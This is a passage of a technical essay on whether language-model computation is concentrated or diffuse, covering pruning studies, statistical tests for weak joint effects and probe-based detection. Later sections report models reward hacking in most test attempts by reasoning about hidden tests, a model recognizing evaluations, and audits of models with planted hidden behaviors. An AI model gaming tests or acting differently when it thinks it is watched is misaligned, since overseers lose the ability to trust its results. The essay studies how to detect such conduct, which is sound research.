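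Grouping has to come before thresholding, because an analyst cannot group nodes that thresholding has already removed. Mazur and colleagues add up each feature's contributions across positions before they prune, so a feature that contributes 0.02 at each of 1,000 positions gets a score of 20.

Recent work suggests that the parts pruning discards often matter, though not always because there are many of them. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) examines a well-known circuit for sentences like the one about John and Mary and finds that it fails to reproduce many of the model's mistakes. Restoring selected omitted components recovered a substantial number of the exact wrong answers while keeping most of the correct ones. A circuit chosen to explain correct answers can leave out components that matter for errors.

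Other studies have had trouble ranking features. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) ablated cross-layer transcoder features one at a time, and most had no effect. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B had any effect, so the ranking of the rest was random. The paper attributes this to redundancy. Gradient-based rankings did better. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a recurrent network that solves puzzles such as Sudoku. Removing the highest-ranked SAE features did about as much damage as removing random ones. Either the computation was spread across many features or the ranking failed to identify the important ones.

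A stricter pruning method can test whether the discarded parts matter together. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) divides a model's weights into small components and looks for those needed to make a particular prediction. While choosing them, it masks the other components at random and in combinations selected to do the most damage. Without this masking, the graphs had far fewer components and often looked interpretable, but many seemed not to reflect how the model worked. Random masking alone was often not enough to fix this. In the model with 1,000 equal units, a search for the most damaging combination would quickly rule out any small circuit, because switching off the other units together would change the answer. A circuit would need at least 751 units to pass.

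## How concentrated the computation in language models is

The model that needs 751 of its 1,000 units is invented, so we need experiments to find out how spread out the computation is in real language models. Researchers have reached different answers, partly because they count different things, and the same model can look concentrated by one count and diffuse by another. Some count the neurons behind a single task. Others count the neurons a model needs to predict ordinary text, the functions each neuron has, or the connections that improve predictions.

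### Neurons behind a single task

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide some of the clearest evidence that computation in language models is concentrated. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, which has more than 450,000 feed-forward neurons, on choosing a singular or plural verb to match its subject. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice. Keeping only about 200 neurons preserved almost all of the behavior, and removing those same neurons eliminated it.

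Marks and colleagues had needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of the same behavior in a much smaller model. According to Arora and colleagues, earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place. A feed-forward block multiplies its neurons' activations by a matrix to produce an output vector, so each coordinate of that vector mixes many neurons. Earlier work scored those coordinates. Scoring the activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a more accurate gradient method then made them as small as circuits of SAE features.

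The count covers only the neurons that distinguish singular from plural. The test sentences follow templates, and the researchers replaced each neuron outside the circuit with its average value. A neuron that does the same thing in every sentence therefore keeps roughly its usual value, so the circuit can omit it even if the model needs it to produce a verb at all. The count also leaves out attention heads. The behavior was much less concentrated in connections than in neurons. When the researchers started from the top 1,000 neurons, they needed about 100,000 connections to recover more than 80% of the behavior.

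In a second experiment, Arora and colleagues asked a version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with high scores, picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 similar questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model name the state instead of its capital.

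This is good evidence that some individual neurons matter a great deal. It provides little evidence about small contributions, because Arora and colleagues kept only neurons that accounted for at least 0.5% of the total score being explained, five times each unit's share in the equal model. They also acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still contains too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

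### Neurons needed for each token

Researchers can remove part of a model and measure how much worse it predicts ordinary text, rather than how much worse it does on one task. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse or Dense?* that several studies of efficiency claim to remove a large share of a model's parameters with little effect on performance, which suggests that the parameters do not contribute equally.

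*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, November 2026) reports an experiment on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small feed-forward blocks called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%.

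Tigges and colleagues conclude that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Strong activations were also easier to describe. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy.

A reply later that month, inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. The authors are little known, and this was their first post on the forum LessWrong. They asked how many of its most active neurons each model had to keep on each token to hold the rise in loss to 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. However, the larger model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000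 to about 286,000. The same happened in all four families of dense models, which have no experts:

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

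The reply also recalculated the share of neurons kept in Goodfire's result. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, or 7.8%, but had left untouched an extra expert that processes every token. Including that expert raises the share to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers it to 12%.

The counts in the table could be too high because the method ranks neurons by activation strength rather than by effect, and a better ranking might need fewer neurons. The method could also exaggerate how much the counts grow with model size, because a 2.9% rise in loss is a stricter limit for a larger model, whose loss is lower to begin with. The limit allows a rise of 0.087 nats when the loss is 3 but only 0.058 when the loss is 2. Repeating the test with a fixed limit in nats would show how much of the growth comes from this difference.

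The Goodfire result and the reply are compatible, since the share of neurons can fall while their number rises. The number matters more to someone who has to read through the contributors, because nobody can read through 286,000. But those neurons support everything the model does to predict a token, including grammar, topic and style. A single behavior could still depend on 100 of them, as in Arora and colleagues' experiment.

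### How many jobs each neuron has

Cammarata's October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which prompted the reply's title, concerns a different quantity, the number of jobs each "neuron pole" has. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Cammarata estimates that in the model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits, and Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, presents the idea as a working hypothesis.

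These estimates are far more optimistic than earlier ones. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata credits better tools and newer model designs for the difference. He also argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence for superposition, a circuit in an image classifier that seemed to store a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. He says no later neuron reads that combination, and concludes that the network was not storing the car feature there.

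If Cammarata is right, an effect spread across neurons should be easier to interpret, because each neuron's contribution has a recognizable meaning. But the effect would be just as spread out. Even if each of the 1,000 equal units did nothing but add a little evidence for the same answer, the model would still need 751 of them.

The 90% figure also depends on how many weak activations the analyst includes. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. He thinks including weak activations mostly adds related topics like these. But a text about a steamship might weakly activate many such neurons, and their contributions could add up even if the text contains none of the neurons' main topics.

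### Connections in a one-layer model

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) counted connections instead of neurons. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and replaced its feed-forward neurons with 4,096 transcoder features. They then calculated a direct connection between every pair of parts that can affect each other, such as an input token and an output token. The expanded model had about 331 million of these connections, called virtual weights, and it reproduced the original exactly when it included an error term for what the transcoder missed.

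Some of these are interference weights, which exist only because the model has to squeeze its connections through 256 dimensions. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever that connection affects the output, it makes the prediction worse, so the size of a connection is a poor guide to its importance.

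Turner and colleagues therefore scored connections in two other ways. Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when they remove the connection, so harmful connections have negative scores. Effectiveness estimates how much the connection changes the model's predictions, for better or worse:

effectiveness = ½ × average over tokens of Varₚ(a)

Here, *a* is the list of amounts the connection adds to the logits of the possible next tokens, and Varₚ is the variance of those amounts, weighted by the model's probabilities. If a connection adds 3 to the logit of a token with a probability of 50%, its effectiveness on that token of text is about 1.1. If the probability is one in a billion, the effectiveness is less than 0.00000001.

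They then removed connections, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text:

| Connections removed | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Most connections therefore do very little on average. But removing 99% of the connections, which left about as many as the original model has parameters, badly damaged the predictions.

Helpfulness takes much more computing to measure, so the researchers estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 connections, using a billion tokens of text. Close to half of them, 47.6%, improved predictions on average. A single connection typically helped on some tokens and hurt on others. The sampled benefit was very uneven, as this table shows, with the last column applying each share to the whole model:

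| Share of total benefit | Share of connections | Number of connections |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.43% | 8 million |
| 99% | 13.6% | 45 million |
| 100% | 47.6% | 158 million |

Getting 90% of the benefit takes almost three times as many connections as the original model has parameters, even though that number looks small as a percentage. The other 10% is spread across about 150 million connections and is not negligible. The model's loss is 4.94 nats lower than that of uniform guessing, so the last 10% would be worth roughly half a nat if the separate benefits added up.

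These percentages are uncertain because 2.43% of the sample is only about 190 connections. A random sample can easily miss a few extremely helpful connections, in which case the true benefit is more concentrated than it is in the sample. Removing many connections together may also have a different effect from removing them separately.

Turner and colleagues conclude that the model is "still dense in this basis". They suspect that different units, such as groups of tokens that share a part of speech, would give a sparser description than individual tokens do. A very small, one-layer model may also be a poor guide to a large one. Still, the researchers could account for every connection in this model, and many millions of them contributed something.

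### How models recall facts

Researchers have spent years trying to find where models store facts. Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023), in *Fact Finding*, studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, using 1,500 athletes. They deliberately chose a task that they expected to involve many neurons, because almost all earlier work had relied on finding a few important components. They identified three stages:

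1. The first two attention layers combine the parts of the athlete's name at its last token.
2. Five feed-forward layers convert the name into a representation that includes the sport.
3. A small number of later attention heads copy the sport to the end of the prompt, where it affects the answer.

The first and last stages were fairly easy to describe, but Nanda and colleagues could not trace the middle stage, the lookup, to specific neurons or even to a single layer. They ruled out the simple explanation that individual neurons recognize a full name and directly output facts about the person. Their best guess for part of the process was that the model turns the name into an arbitrary code and then looks up the sport from that code, but they considered this explanation messy and incomplete.

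They also suggested that the difficulty arose because the model only had to memorize the facts. A model that has to generalize may use meaningful intermediate steps, but there is little reason to expect them in memorization. If so, the small contributions behind a memorized fact might have no separate meanings. The result was still easy to read from the model's activations, where a direction represented the sport. Nanda later called the findings fairly negative and said they had moved him away from the goal of fully reverse-engineering models.

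Chughtai and colleagues (2024) traced factual recall to several mechanisms whose contributions add up. They thought the sum was more robust than any single mechanism and expected the pattern to extend to other tasks, although their dataset was small. They found some of these mechanisms only by looking beyond the narrow circuits that earlier work had studied. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) similarly reports that models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. For example, one neuron promotes tokens such as "5", "05" and "005", and the paper classifies it under two heuristics, one for results that match a digit pattern and one for results between 4 and 6.

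Newer studies disagree about how concentrated factual recall is. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg looked for the smallest sets of layers that two 8-billion-parameter models need to retrieve a fact (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*). These sets often skipped layers, which fits Nanda and colleagues' failure to find one location. By contrast, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) found neurons that respond to particular entities, such as a person or thing (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*). The neurons for 200 entities were mostly in early layers, and suppressing those for one entity made models fail on questions about it.

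The two findings can both be true. A neuron that recognizes a person may be necessary for recalling any fact about that person, while many other neurons supply the facts. Removing that neuron would then cause a complete failure without showing how many others were involved. The number of neurons whose removal breaks a behavior can therefore be smaller than the number that produce it.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. They conclude that facts are spread across many neurons but can still be interpreted. They also found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled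 cases.

One of their examples shows why the output matters. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron promotes "John" in two prompts with little in common, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and the other about who wrote the Gospel of John. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, reports that neurons can also help an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models.

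Shone and Dunlap's results show that an effect can require many neurons and still be intelligible. This may not apply to the early layers where Nanda and colleagues struggled, because neurons that promote an answer near the end of a model may be easier to interpret than neurons that retrieve it.

### Training models to be concentrated

Another approach is to train a model so that its computation has to be concentrated. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models on Python code and forced most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that performed well. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models with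 the same training loss.

One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 connections to determine whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. Another uses only seven nodes to track whether a list is nested inside another list. One attention head in this circuit averages a signal for opening brackets over all the earlier tokens, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough. The second circuit shows that a computation can be concentrated in a few components even when the evidence it uses is spread across many tokens.

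Gao and colleagues used their understanding of that circuit to predict a mistake the model would make on very long lists. Each bracket counts for less in the average when the list is long, so the model fails to detect that the list is nested. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake, which is some evidence that they use a similar method.

The sparse models took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing to train and run as dense models of similar ability. At a fixed model size, making the weights sparser reduced ability, and Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect such models ever to match the most capable ones. The extra computing required suggests that spreading a computation over many shared weights is efficient, so ordinary training puts little pressure on models to avoid it.

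The small circuits may also be unfaithful to the model's computation. Gao and colleagues found that a circuit still performed its task when they replaced every node outside it with that node's average, and that removing the circuit severely damaged performance. They acknowledge that this test is imperfect. According to Turner and colleagues, Drori repeated the set-up and found that the circuits can misrepresent the model's computation despite being small and easy to read.

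### What a small rise in average loss can hide

Tigges and colleagues, the authors of the reply, and Turner and colleagues all judged removals by the average loss. This is a reasonable measure of how well a model predicts text in general, but it can hide the loss of a rare behavior. If a removal affects only some tokens, then:

rise in average loss = share of tokens affected × average rise on those tokens

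Suppose that a model has a loss of 2 nats, so a 2.9% rise is 0.058 nats. Suppose also that it sometimes uses 1,000 weak units like those in the equal model to produce an answer. Removing all of them lowers the answer's log-odds from 5 to −15, and if that answer is the correct next token, the loss on it rises by about 15 nats. The table shows the effect on the average:

| How often the behavior occurs | Rise in average loss (nats) |
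|---|---|
| One token in 260 | 0.058 |
| One token in 10,000 | 0.0015 |
| One token in 1 million | 0.000015 |

The model could lose this behavior completely on one token in 260 and stay within the 2.9% limit. The same average rise could also come from a small, harmless change that makes the correct token about 6% less probable everywhere, so we can't tell from the average which one happened.

Bushnaq (2024) argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that an SAE that captured only half of a model's features, or even a tenth, might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a nat. He noted that the same rise is more serious when the loss is already low, so going from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than going from 4.5 to 5.0. By his estimate, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time made a model predict text about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute.

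The severity of the problem depends on how researchers choose what to remove. Tigges and colleagues chose separately for each token, so they would keep a usually inactive neuron whenever it was strongly active. A rare behavior would probably survive if it depends on a few strong activations, but it might not if it depends on many weak ones. A small rise in average loss would not rule out the loss of such a behavior.

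Turner and colleagues removed the same connections on every input, using scores averaged over about 537 million tokens. A connection that matters on only one token in a million has its score divided by a million, so it can rank below a connection that has a tiny effect on every token. Their method could therefore remove a rare behavior, even one that depends on only a few connections.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, testingthewaters (2026) asked which prompts and documents the researchers had used, and suggested testing the same methods on unusual inputs, including nonsense, jailbreaks, system prompts, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. A model might respond to these inputs with behavior that ordinary text rarely reveals.

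Researchers could make these results more informative by reporting the largest rises in loss as well as the average. For a known behavior, they could measure how much the removal changes its log-odds on prompts that produce it. In the example above, the log-odds would fall by 20 on every such prompt, even if those prompts were rare in ordinary text.

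## Detecting a joint effect without locating its parts

An analyst can ask whether a group of units has an effect, or which units produce it. Even on prompts that produce the behavior, each unit's share of the effect may be too small to measure. The joint effect may still be easy to detect, because the shares add up faster than the noise does.

Suppose an analyst measures the effect of each of 1,000 units and standardizes the results, so that noise alone has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each unit shifts its own measurement by 0.1. If the analyst tests every unit at the 5% level, about 51 will appear significant, compared with 50 if no unit had an effect. The sum of the measurements shifts by 100, and if the noise is independent, the sum has a standard deviation of about 32, the square root of 1,000. The expected sum is therefore about 3.2 standard deviations from zero, and a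 test of the sum at the same level would detect the effect 89% of the time.

### Sample sizes for the model with 1,000 equal units

In the model with 1,000 equal units, removing one unit lowers the log-odds by 0.02. Suppose the measured drop also varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 0.5. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop, the analyst needs this many prompts:

number of prompts = (z + 0.84)² × (noise / drop)²

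Here z is the number of standard errors a result must exceed to count as significant. It is 1.96 for a single test at the 5% level and 4.06 after a Bonferroni correction for 1,000 tests.

| What the analyst removes | Drop in log-odds | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| One unit, tested alone | 0.02 | 4,900 |
| One unit, corrected for 1,000 tests | 0.02 | 15,000 |
| A group of 100 units | 2 | 1 |

The last row assumes that removing 100 units produces no more noise than removing one. If each removal adds its own independent noise of 0.5, the group's noise is 5 and the analyst needs 49 prompts. If the noise is the same for every unit on a given prompt, it grows as fast as the effect, so the analyst needs 4,900 prompts and grouping saves no prompts.

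The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the sign of each effect, or at least that all the effects in the group have the same sign, since opposing effects cancel. When the signs are unknown, the analyst can square the separate measurements before adding them. Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan (2010), in *Global testing under sparse alternatives*, show that this test is close to the best possible if the number of units with an effect is at least about the square root of the number tested. They note that the test does not identify those units.

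Squaring prevents cancellation but requires much more data. The squares of 1,000 noise measurements add up to about 1,000, give or take 45, and shifts of 0.1 raise that total by only 10. Each shift would have to be about 0.38 for the effect to stand out as clearly as it did in the signed sum. Reaching that size relative to the noise takes 14 times as many prompts.

The sum of squares also works badly when only one unit matters. Among a million measurements, a single shift has to be roughly 32 standard deviations for the sum of squares to detect it, but only about 5 for a test of the largest measurement to detect it. An analyst who doesn't know how widely an effect is spread therefore can't rely on either test alone.

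### Higher criticism

Between these extremes, a few hundred weak effects may be mixed with a very large number of irrelevant measurements. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed a test for this situation from a story that the statistician John Tukey told his students. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed testing whether the number of significant results is itself surprising. Donoho and Jin extended this from the 5% level to a whole range of levels:

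higher criticism = the largest value, over all levels α up to a chosen limit, of √n × (share of tests significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α))

Tukey's example scores −0.43 at the 5% level, so it contains no evidence of an effect.

In one of their simulations, Donoho and Jin drew a million measurements from pure noise and then replaced 1,000 of them with measurements shifted by 2.04. A Bonferroni correction at the 5% level would detect an average of 0.5 of these 1,000. The signed sum is only about 2 standard errors from zero. But noise alone should produce about 23 values above 4.07, and this data has about 44. That excess is more than four times its standard deviation, so the analyst can be confident that some effects exist. The analyst can't locate them, because only about half of the 44 values are shifted measurements, with nothing to show which half, and the other 98% of the shifted measurements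 lie below 4.07.

Jin and Ke (2014), in *Rare and Weak effects in Large-Scale Inference*, give formulas for the shift needed to detect effects and for the shift needed to locate them. Applied to a million measurements with independent noise, they give these values:

| Measurements with a real effect | Shift needed to detect that some exist | Shift needed to locate most of them | Shift needed to locate all of them |
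|---|---|---|---|
| 251 | 1.7 | 4.1 | 8.6 |
| 32 | 2.6 | 4.6 | 7.9 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.9 |

With 251 real effects and a shift of 3, for example, a test can show that effects exist, but no method can reliably separate most of them from noise. The data don't contain enough information to do so, so a better ranking method would not help.

The formulas become exact only as the number of measurements grows without limit, and this convergence can be very slow. Donoho and Jin calculated one case in which the signal is detectable in theory but would still not stand out among ten billion measurements.

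Higher criticism matters most when the number of relevant units is below the square root of the total, which is 192 for GPT-2's 36,864 neurons. If 1,000 neurons shared an effect, the signed sum would be a reasonable test, but the irrelevant neurons would add noise to it. A shift of 0.1 in each relevant neuron would move the sum by only half a standard error, and the analyst would need about 37 times as many prompts to get back to 3.2 standard errors.

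Measurements of different neurons on the same prompts are also unlikely to be independent. Jin and Ke adapt the test to correlated noise, but they assume that the analyst knows the correlations or can estimate them well. The analyst can instead compare the result with results from shuffled data. In *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects* (2014), Donoho and Jin applied their test to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukemia. The usual assumptions gave a p-value of about 0.00005, whereas shuffling gave about 0.01. Both support a real difference between the types, but the usual assumptions made the evidence look much stronger. For a network, the analyst should shuffle the labels of whole prompts, which preserves the correlations between neurons.

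### Human height

In genetics, researchers detected a joint effect long before they could locate most of its parts. Studies of families suggest that inherited differences account for about 80% of the variation in human height. By 2010, researchers had tested hundreds of thousands of common genetic variants one at a time, in tens of thousands of people, and found about 50 associated with height. Together, these explained only about 5% of the variation.

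Yang, Benyamin and colleagues (2010), in *Common SNPs explain a large proportion of heritability for human height*, showed that much of the rest came from additive effects too small to pass the strict threshold for a single variant. Some researchers had suggested that interactions between genes might account for it. The study used data on 294,831 variants from 3,925 people who were not closely related. In effect, it checked whether pairs of people who share slightly more variants also differ slightly less in height. This method estimates the variation that all the variants explain together, without testing each one separately or determining whether it makes people taller or shorter.

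The estimate was 45%, with a standard error of 8 percentage points. If independent variants contributed equally to that 45%, each would shift its own test result by only about 0.08 standard errors, slightly less than in the example with 1,000 units.

A joint estimate can contain errors that a list of variants might reveal. *Methodological Considerations in Estimation of Phenotype Heritability Using Genome-Wide SNP Data* reports a very similar figure, 44.7%, for 14,419 African-American adults, but warns that distant family relationships among the participants could bias such estimates. Relatives may share an environment as well as genes. Yang and colleagues had tried to prevent this bias by excluding one person from any pair more closely related than roughly second or third cousins, and they found no sign that the remaining relationships accounted for the result.

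Later work largely confirmed the estimate by finding the variants. *A saturated map of common genetic variants associated with human height* (Yengo, Vedantam and colleagues, 2022) combined data from 5.4 million people and identified 12,111 independent variants. In people of European ancestry, these explained 40% of the variation in height. Locating the variants took almost 1,400 times as many people as estimating their combined effect. Even so, many of them probably only mark a stretch of DNA that contains the cause. These stretches averaged about 90,000 DNA letters and together covered 21% of the genome.

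Yengo and colleagues also found that they could identify the biological pathways involved, such as those that affect bone growth, with smaller samples than they needed to identify particular genes or variants. Similarly, an analyst studying a network might be able to identify a layer or a family of related features before any single neuron.

### What changes when the analyst can intervene

The comparison with genetics fails because analysts can intervene freely on a network. Geneticists studying height have to infer effects from the people and variants that exist, but an analyst can measure the effect of any unit or group directly by ablating it on as many prompts as the computing budget allows.

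Intervention also makes it possible to locate the parts with fewer runs. In the equal model, removing units one at a time takes 15,000 prompts for each of 1,000 units, or 15 million runs. If the analyst instead removes a random half of the units in each run and uses regression to estimate all 1,000 contributions together, every run provides information about every unit. About 60,000 runs then give the same precision, if the noise is still 0.5.

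That reduction in runs depends on the contributions being additive, and removing half of a real network's neurons would probably disrupt much of its other behavior. Removing ten random units per run disrupts the network less but takes about 1.5 million runs. The analyst therefore has to choose between doing more runs and disrupting the network more in each one.

A few group ablations can also show whether the effect has a small source. The analyst divides the units in half at random and removes each half in turn. If one unit causes nearly all of the effect, removing only one of the halves will have a large effect, and the analyst can keep dividing that half to isolate the unit. In the equal model, each half contributes 10, each quarter 5 and each eighth 2.5. This pattern is good evidence of a diffuse effect if the analyst measures log-odds and if redundancy and self-repair are small.

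### Probes and difference-of-means directions

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to recognize something, such as a harmful request. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a weight for each coordinate of the activations and uses the weighted sum as its score. Because the sum includes every coordinate, the probe can use a signal that is too weak to see in any one of them. An even simpler method is to average the activations on examples with the behavior and subtract the average on examples without it. The coordinates of the resulting difference-of-means direction serve as the weights. In both methods, the labeled examples determine the sign of each weight, whereas a plain sum adds every coordinate with the same sign.

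Suppose a behavior shifts each of 1,000 coordinates by 0.1 standard deviations, with independent noise. A classifier's AUC is the probability that it scores a random example with the behavior above a random example without it, so random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A single coordinate has an AUC of 0.53. The table shows how well the difference-of-means direction classifies examples, and how many coordinates an analyst could identify individually from the same data.

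| Labeled examples of each kind | AUC of the direction | Coordinates that pass a corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 200 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 2,000 | 0.98 | 186 |
| 5,000 | 0.99 | 827 |

With 200 examples of each kind, the direction is a good detector, even though the analyst can identify only about one of the 1,000 coordinates behind it.

Probing works only if the contributions reach a place where the probe can read them together. A probe on a middle layer cannot detect what later layers add. If the 1,000 equal units were spread evenly through the network and wrote directly to the output, a probe halfway up could read only half of their effect.

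How a probe combines tokens matters for a similar reason. A standard linear probe averages its scores over all the tokens in a text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) that existing probes trained on short prompts generalized poorly to long ones. In a long text, averaging can dilute a harmful passage of only a few tokens. Their alternative, MultiMax, computes several scores for each token, takes the highest value of each score in the text and adds them. That should help when the evidence is in a few tokens, but it would discard most of the evidence if every token contributed a little.

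### Recent results on reward hacking

Several groups have recently used probes to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026) examined three of the most capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three tests of AI agents. The models reward hacked in 50% to 96% of attempts, depending on the model and the test. The reward hacking included reasoning about hidden tests and copying remembered solutions.

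Goodfire found a difference-of-means direction for this behavior using simple, artificial code examples. Probes caught cases that another language model missed when it read the models' written reasoning, and they generalized well beyond their training data. The internet passages that most strongly activated the direction included one about computers designed to do well on speed tests and another about a program that cheated by hiding information. This suggests the direction represents something broader than a quirk of the code examples.

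In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their detector on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. The detector combines scores from the model's activations with simple features of the code the model wrote. On programming problems outside the training data, it had an average AUC of 0.997 and added 8 milliseconds of processing. When they used a version of the detector to penalize shortcuts during further training, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%.

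These results show that an analyst can detect a behavior from activations without first finding the neurons responsible, but they don't establish that the signal is diffuse. A linear probe would also do well if a few neurons carried most of the signal, and the features of the finished code contributed to the 0.997. Training probes on progressively fewer coordinates would help show how widely the signal is spread. If the best ten coordinates did almost as well as all of them, the signal would be available in a concentrated form, even if the rest of the network also carried it.

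### Labels and causes

Jiang and colleagues trained the HACKTRACE detector on 133,009 labeled attempts, of which 26,329 contained shortcuts. Only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt contained a shortcut, so they used prompts that permitted or encouraged cheating to collect more. Detection still worked without the permissive wording, with AUCs from 0.96 to 1.00. But the researchers had to know what they were looking for before they could write the prompts or label the results.

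Nanda describes the same limitation in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about an interpretability team's work at Google DeepMind. The team found that simple probes and directions worked better than sparse autoencoders when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. Sparse autoencoders were more useful for suggesting unexpected explanations. The joint estimate for height also began with a known trait, since Yang and colleagues had measured everyone's height. An analyst who doesn't yet suspect a behavior has nothing to label and no output to measure, unless another tool, such as one that describes activations in text, provides a candidate.

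A direction can also predict a behavior without causing it. Suppose a model cheats mostly when a task is impossible. A probe could predict cheating by detecting impossible tasks, even if the cheating depended on something else. More labeled examples of the same kind would make the probe more accurate, but its direction still might not cause the cheating.

To test whether a direction causes a behavior, the analyst can subtract it from the activations and see whether the behavior changes. Nanda describes how Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognized when it was being tested. They took the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user. Subtracting that difference appeared to stop the model from treating an evaluation as a test. This is much better evidence that the direction has a causal role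 than accurate prediction would be, but the analyst also needs to subtract random directions of the same size to rule out the possibility that the change came from disrupting the model in general.

If subtracting the direction doesn't change the behavior, the result is harder to interpret, because the direction may only accompany the behavior without causing it, or later layers may have compensated for the change. Even when the subtraction does change the behavior, it doesn't show how many earlier units contribute to the direction.

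## Whether an interpretability audit would miss diffuse control

In an interpretability audit, investigators use a model's internals to look for hidden or unwanted behavior, often without knowing what they will find. The argument that they would miss a behavior produced by many small contributions has four premises:

1. Auditors score a model's units and examine the ones at the top of the ranking.
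2. When a cause is diffuse, none of its units reaches the top.
3. The small contributions do not pass through a common direction that an auditor could read.
4. Auditors do not test what many low-ranked units do together.

If all four are true, an audit can score every unit correctly and still miss the behavior. If any is false, the audit might find it. The argument also depends on the behavior not showing up in ordinary conversation. An auditor who sees a model flatter its users, for example, has already found the flattery, regardless of how many neurons produce it.

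### What auditors look at

Some audit tools work by ranking. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviors in 56 models and sent an AI agent to find them. One of the agent's tools runs an SAE on the model's activations for 50 generic prompts. At each token it lists the 50 most active features, and a language model then discards the tokens whose features have no common theme. Sheshadri and colleagues added this filter because incoherent lists probably reflect noise and the raw output was too long for the agent to use.

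Both steps favor concentrated signals. A feature that is weakly active at every token never enters the top 50. If 1,000 features with different meanings each contributed a little to an answer, the filter would probably treat any list of them as noise.

Many other auditing tools don't rank units. Some translate a whole activation vector into text or answer questions about it, and others use only what the model writes. The premise about rankings is therefore true of SAE tools and attribution graphs, but not of auditing in general.

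The premise that no unit of a diffuse cause reaches the top of the attribution ranking is almost true by definition, but only for the units the auditor chose. In the earlier rotation example, an effect spread equally across 1,000 coordinates lay entirely along one direction after the rotation. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether a real model contains such a direction and whether an auditor could find it.

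### Whether the contributions meet in one direction

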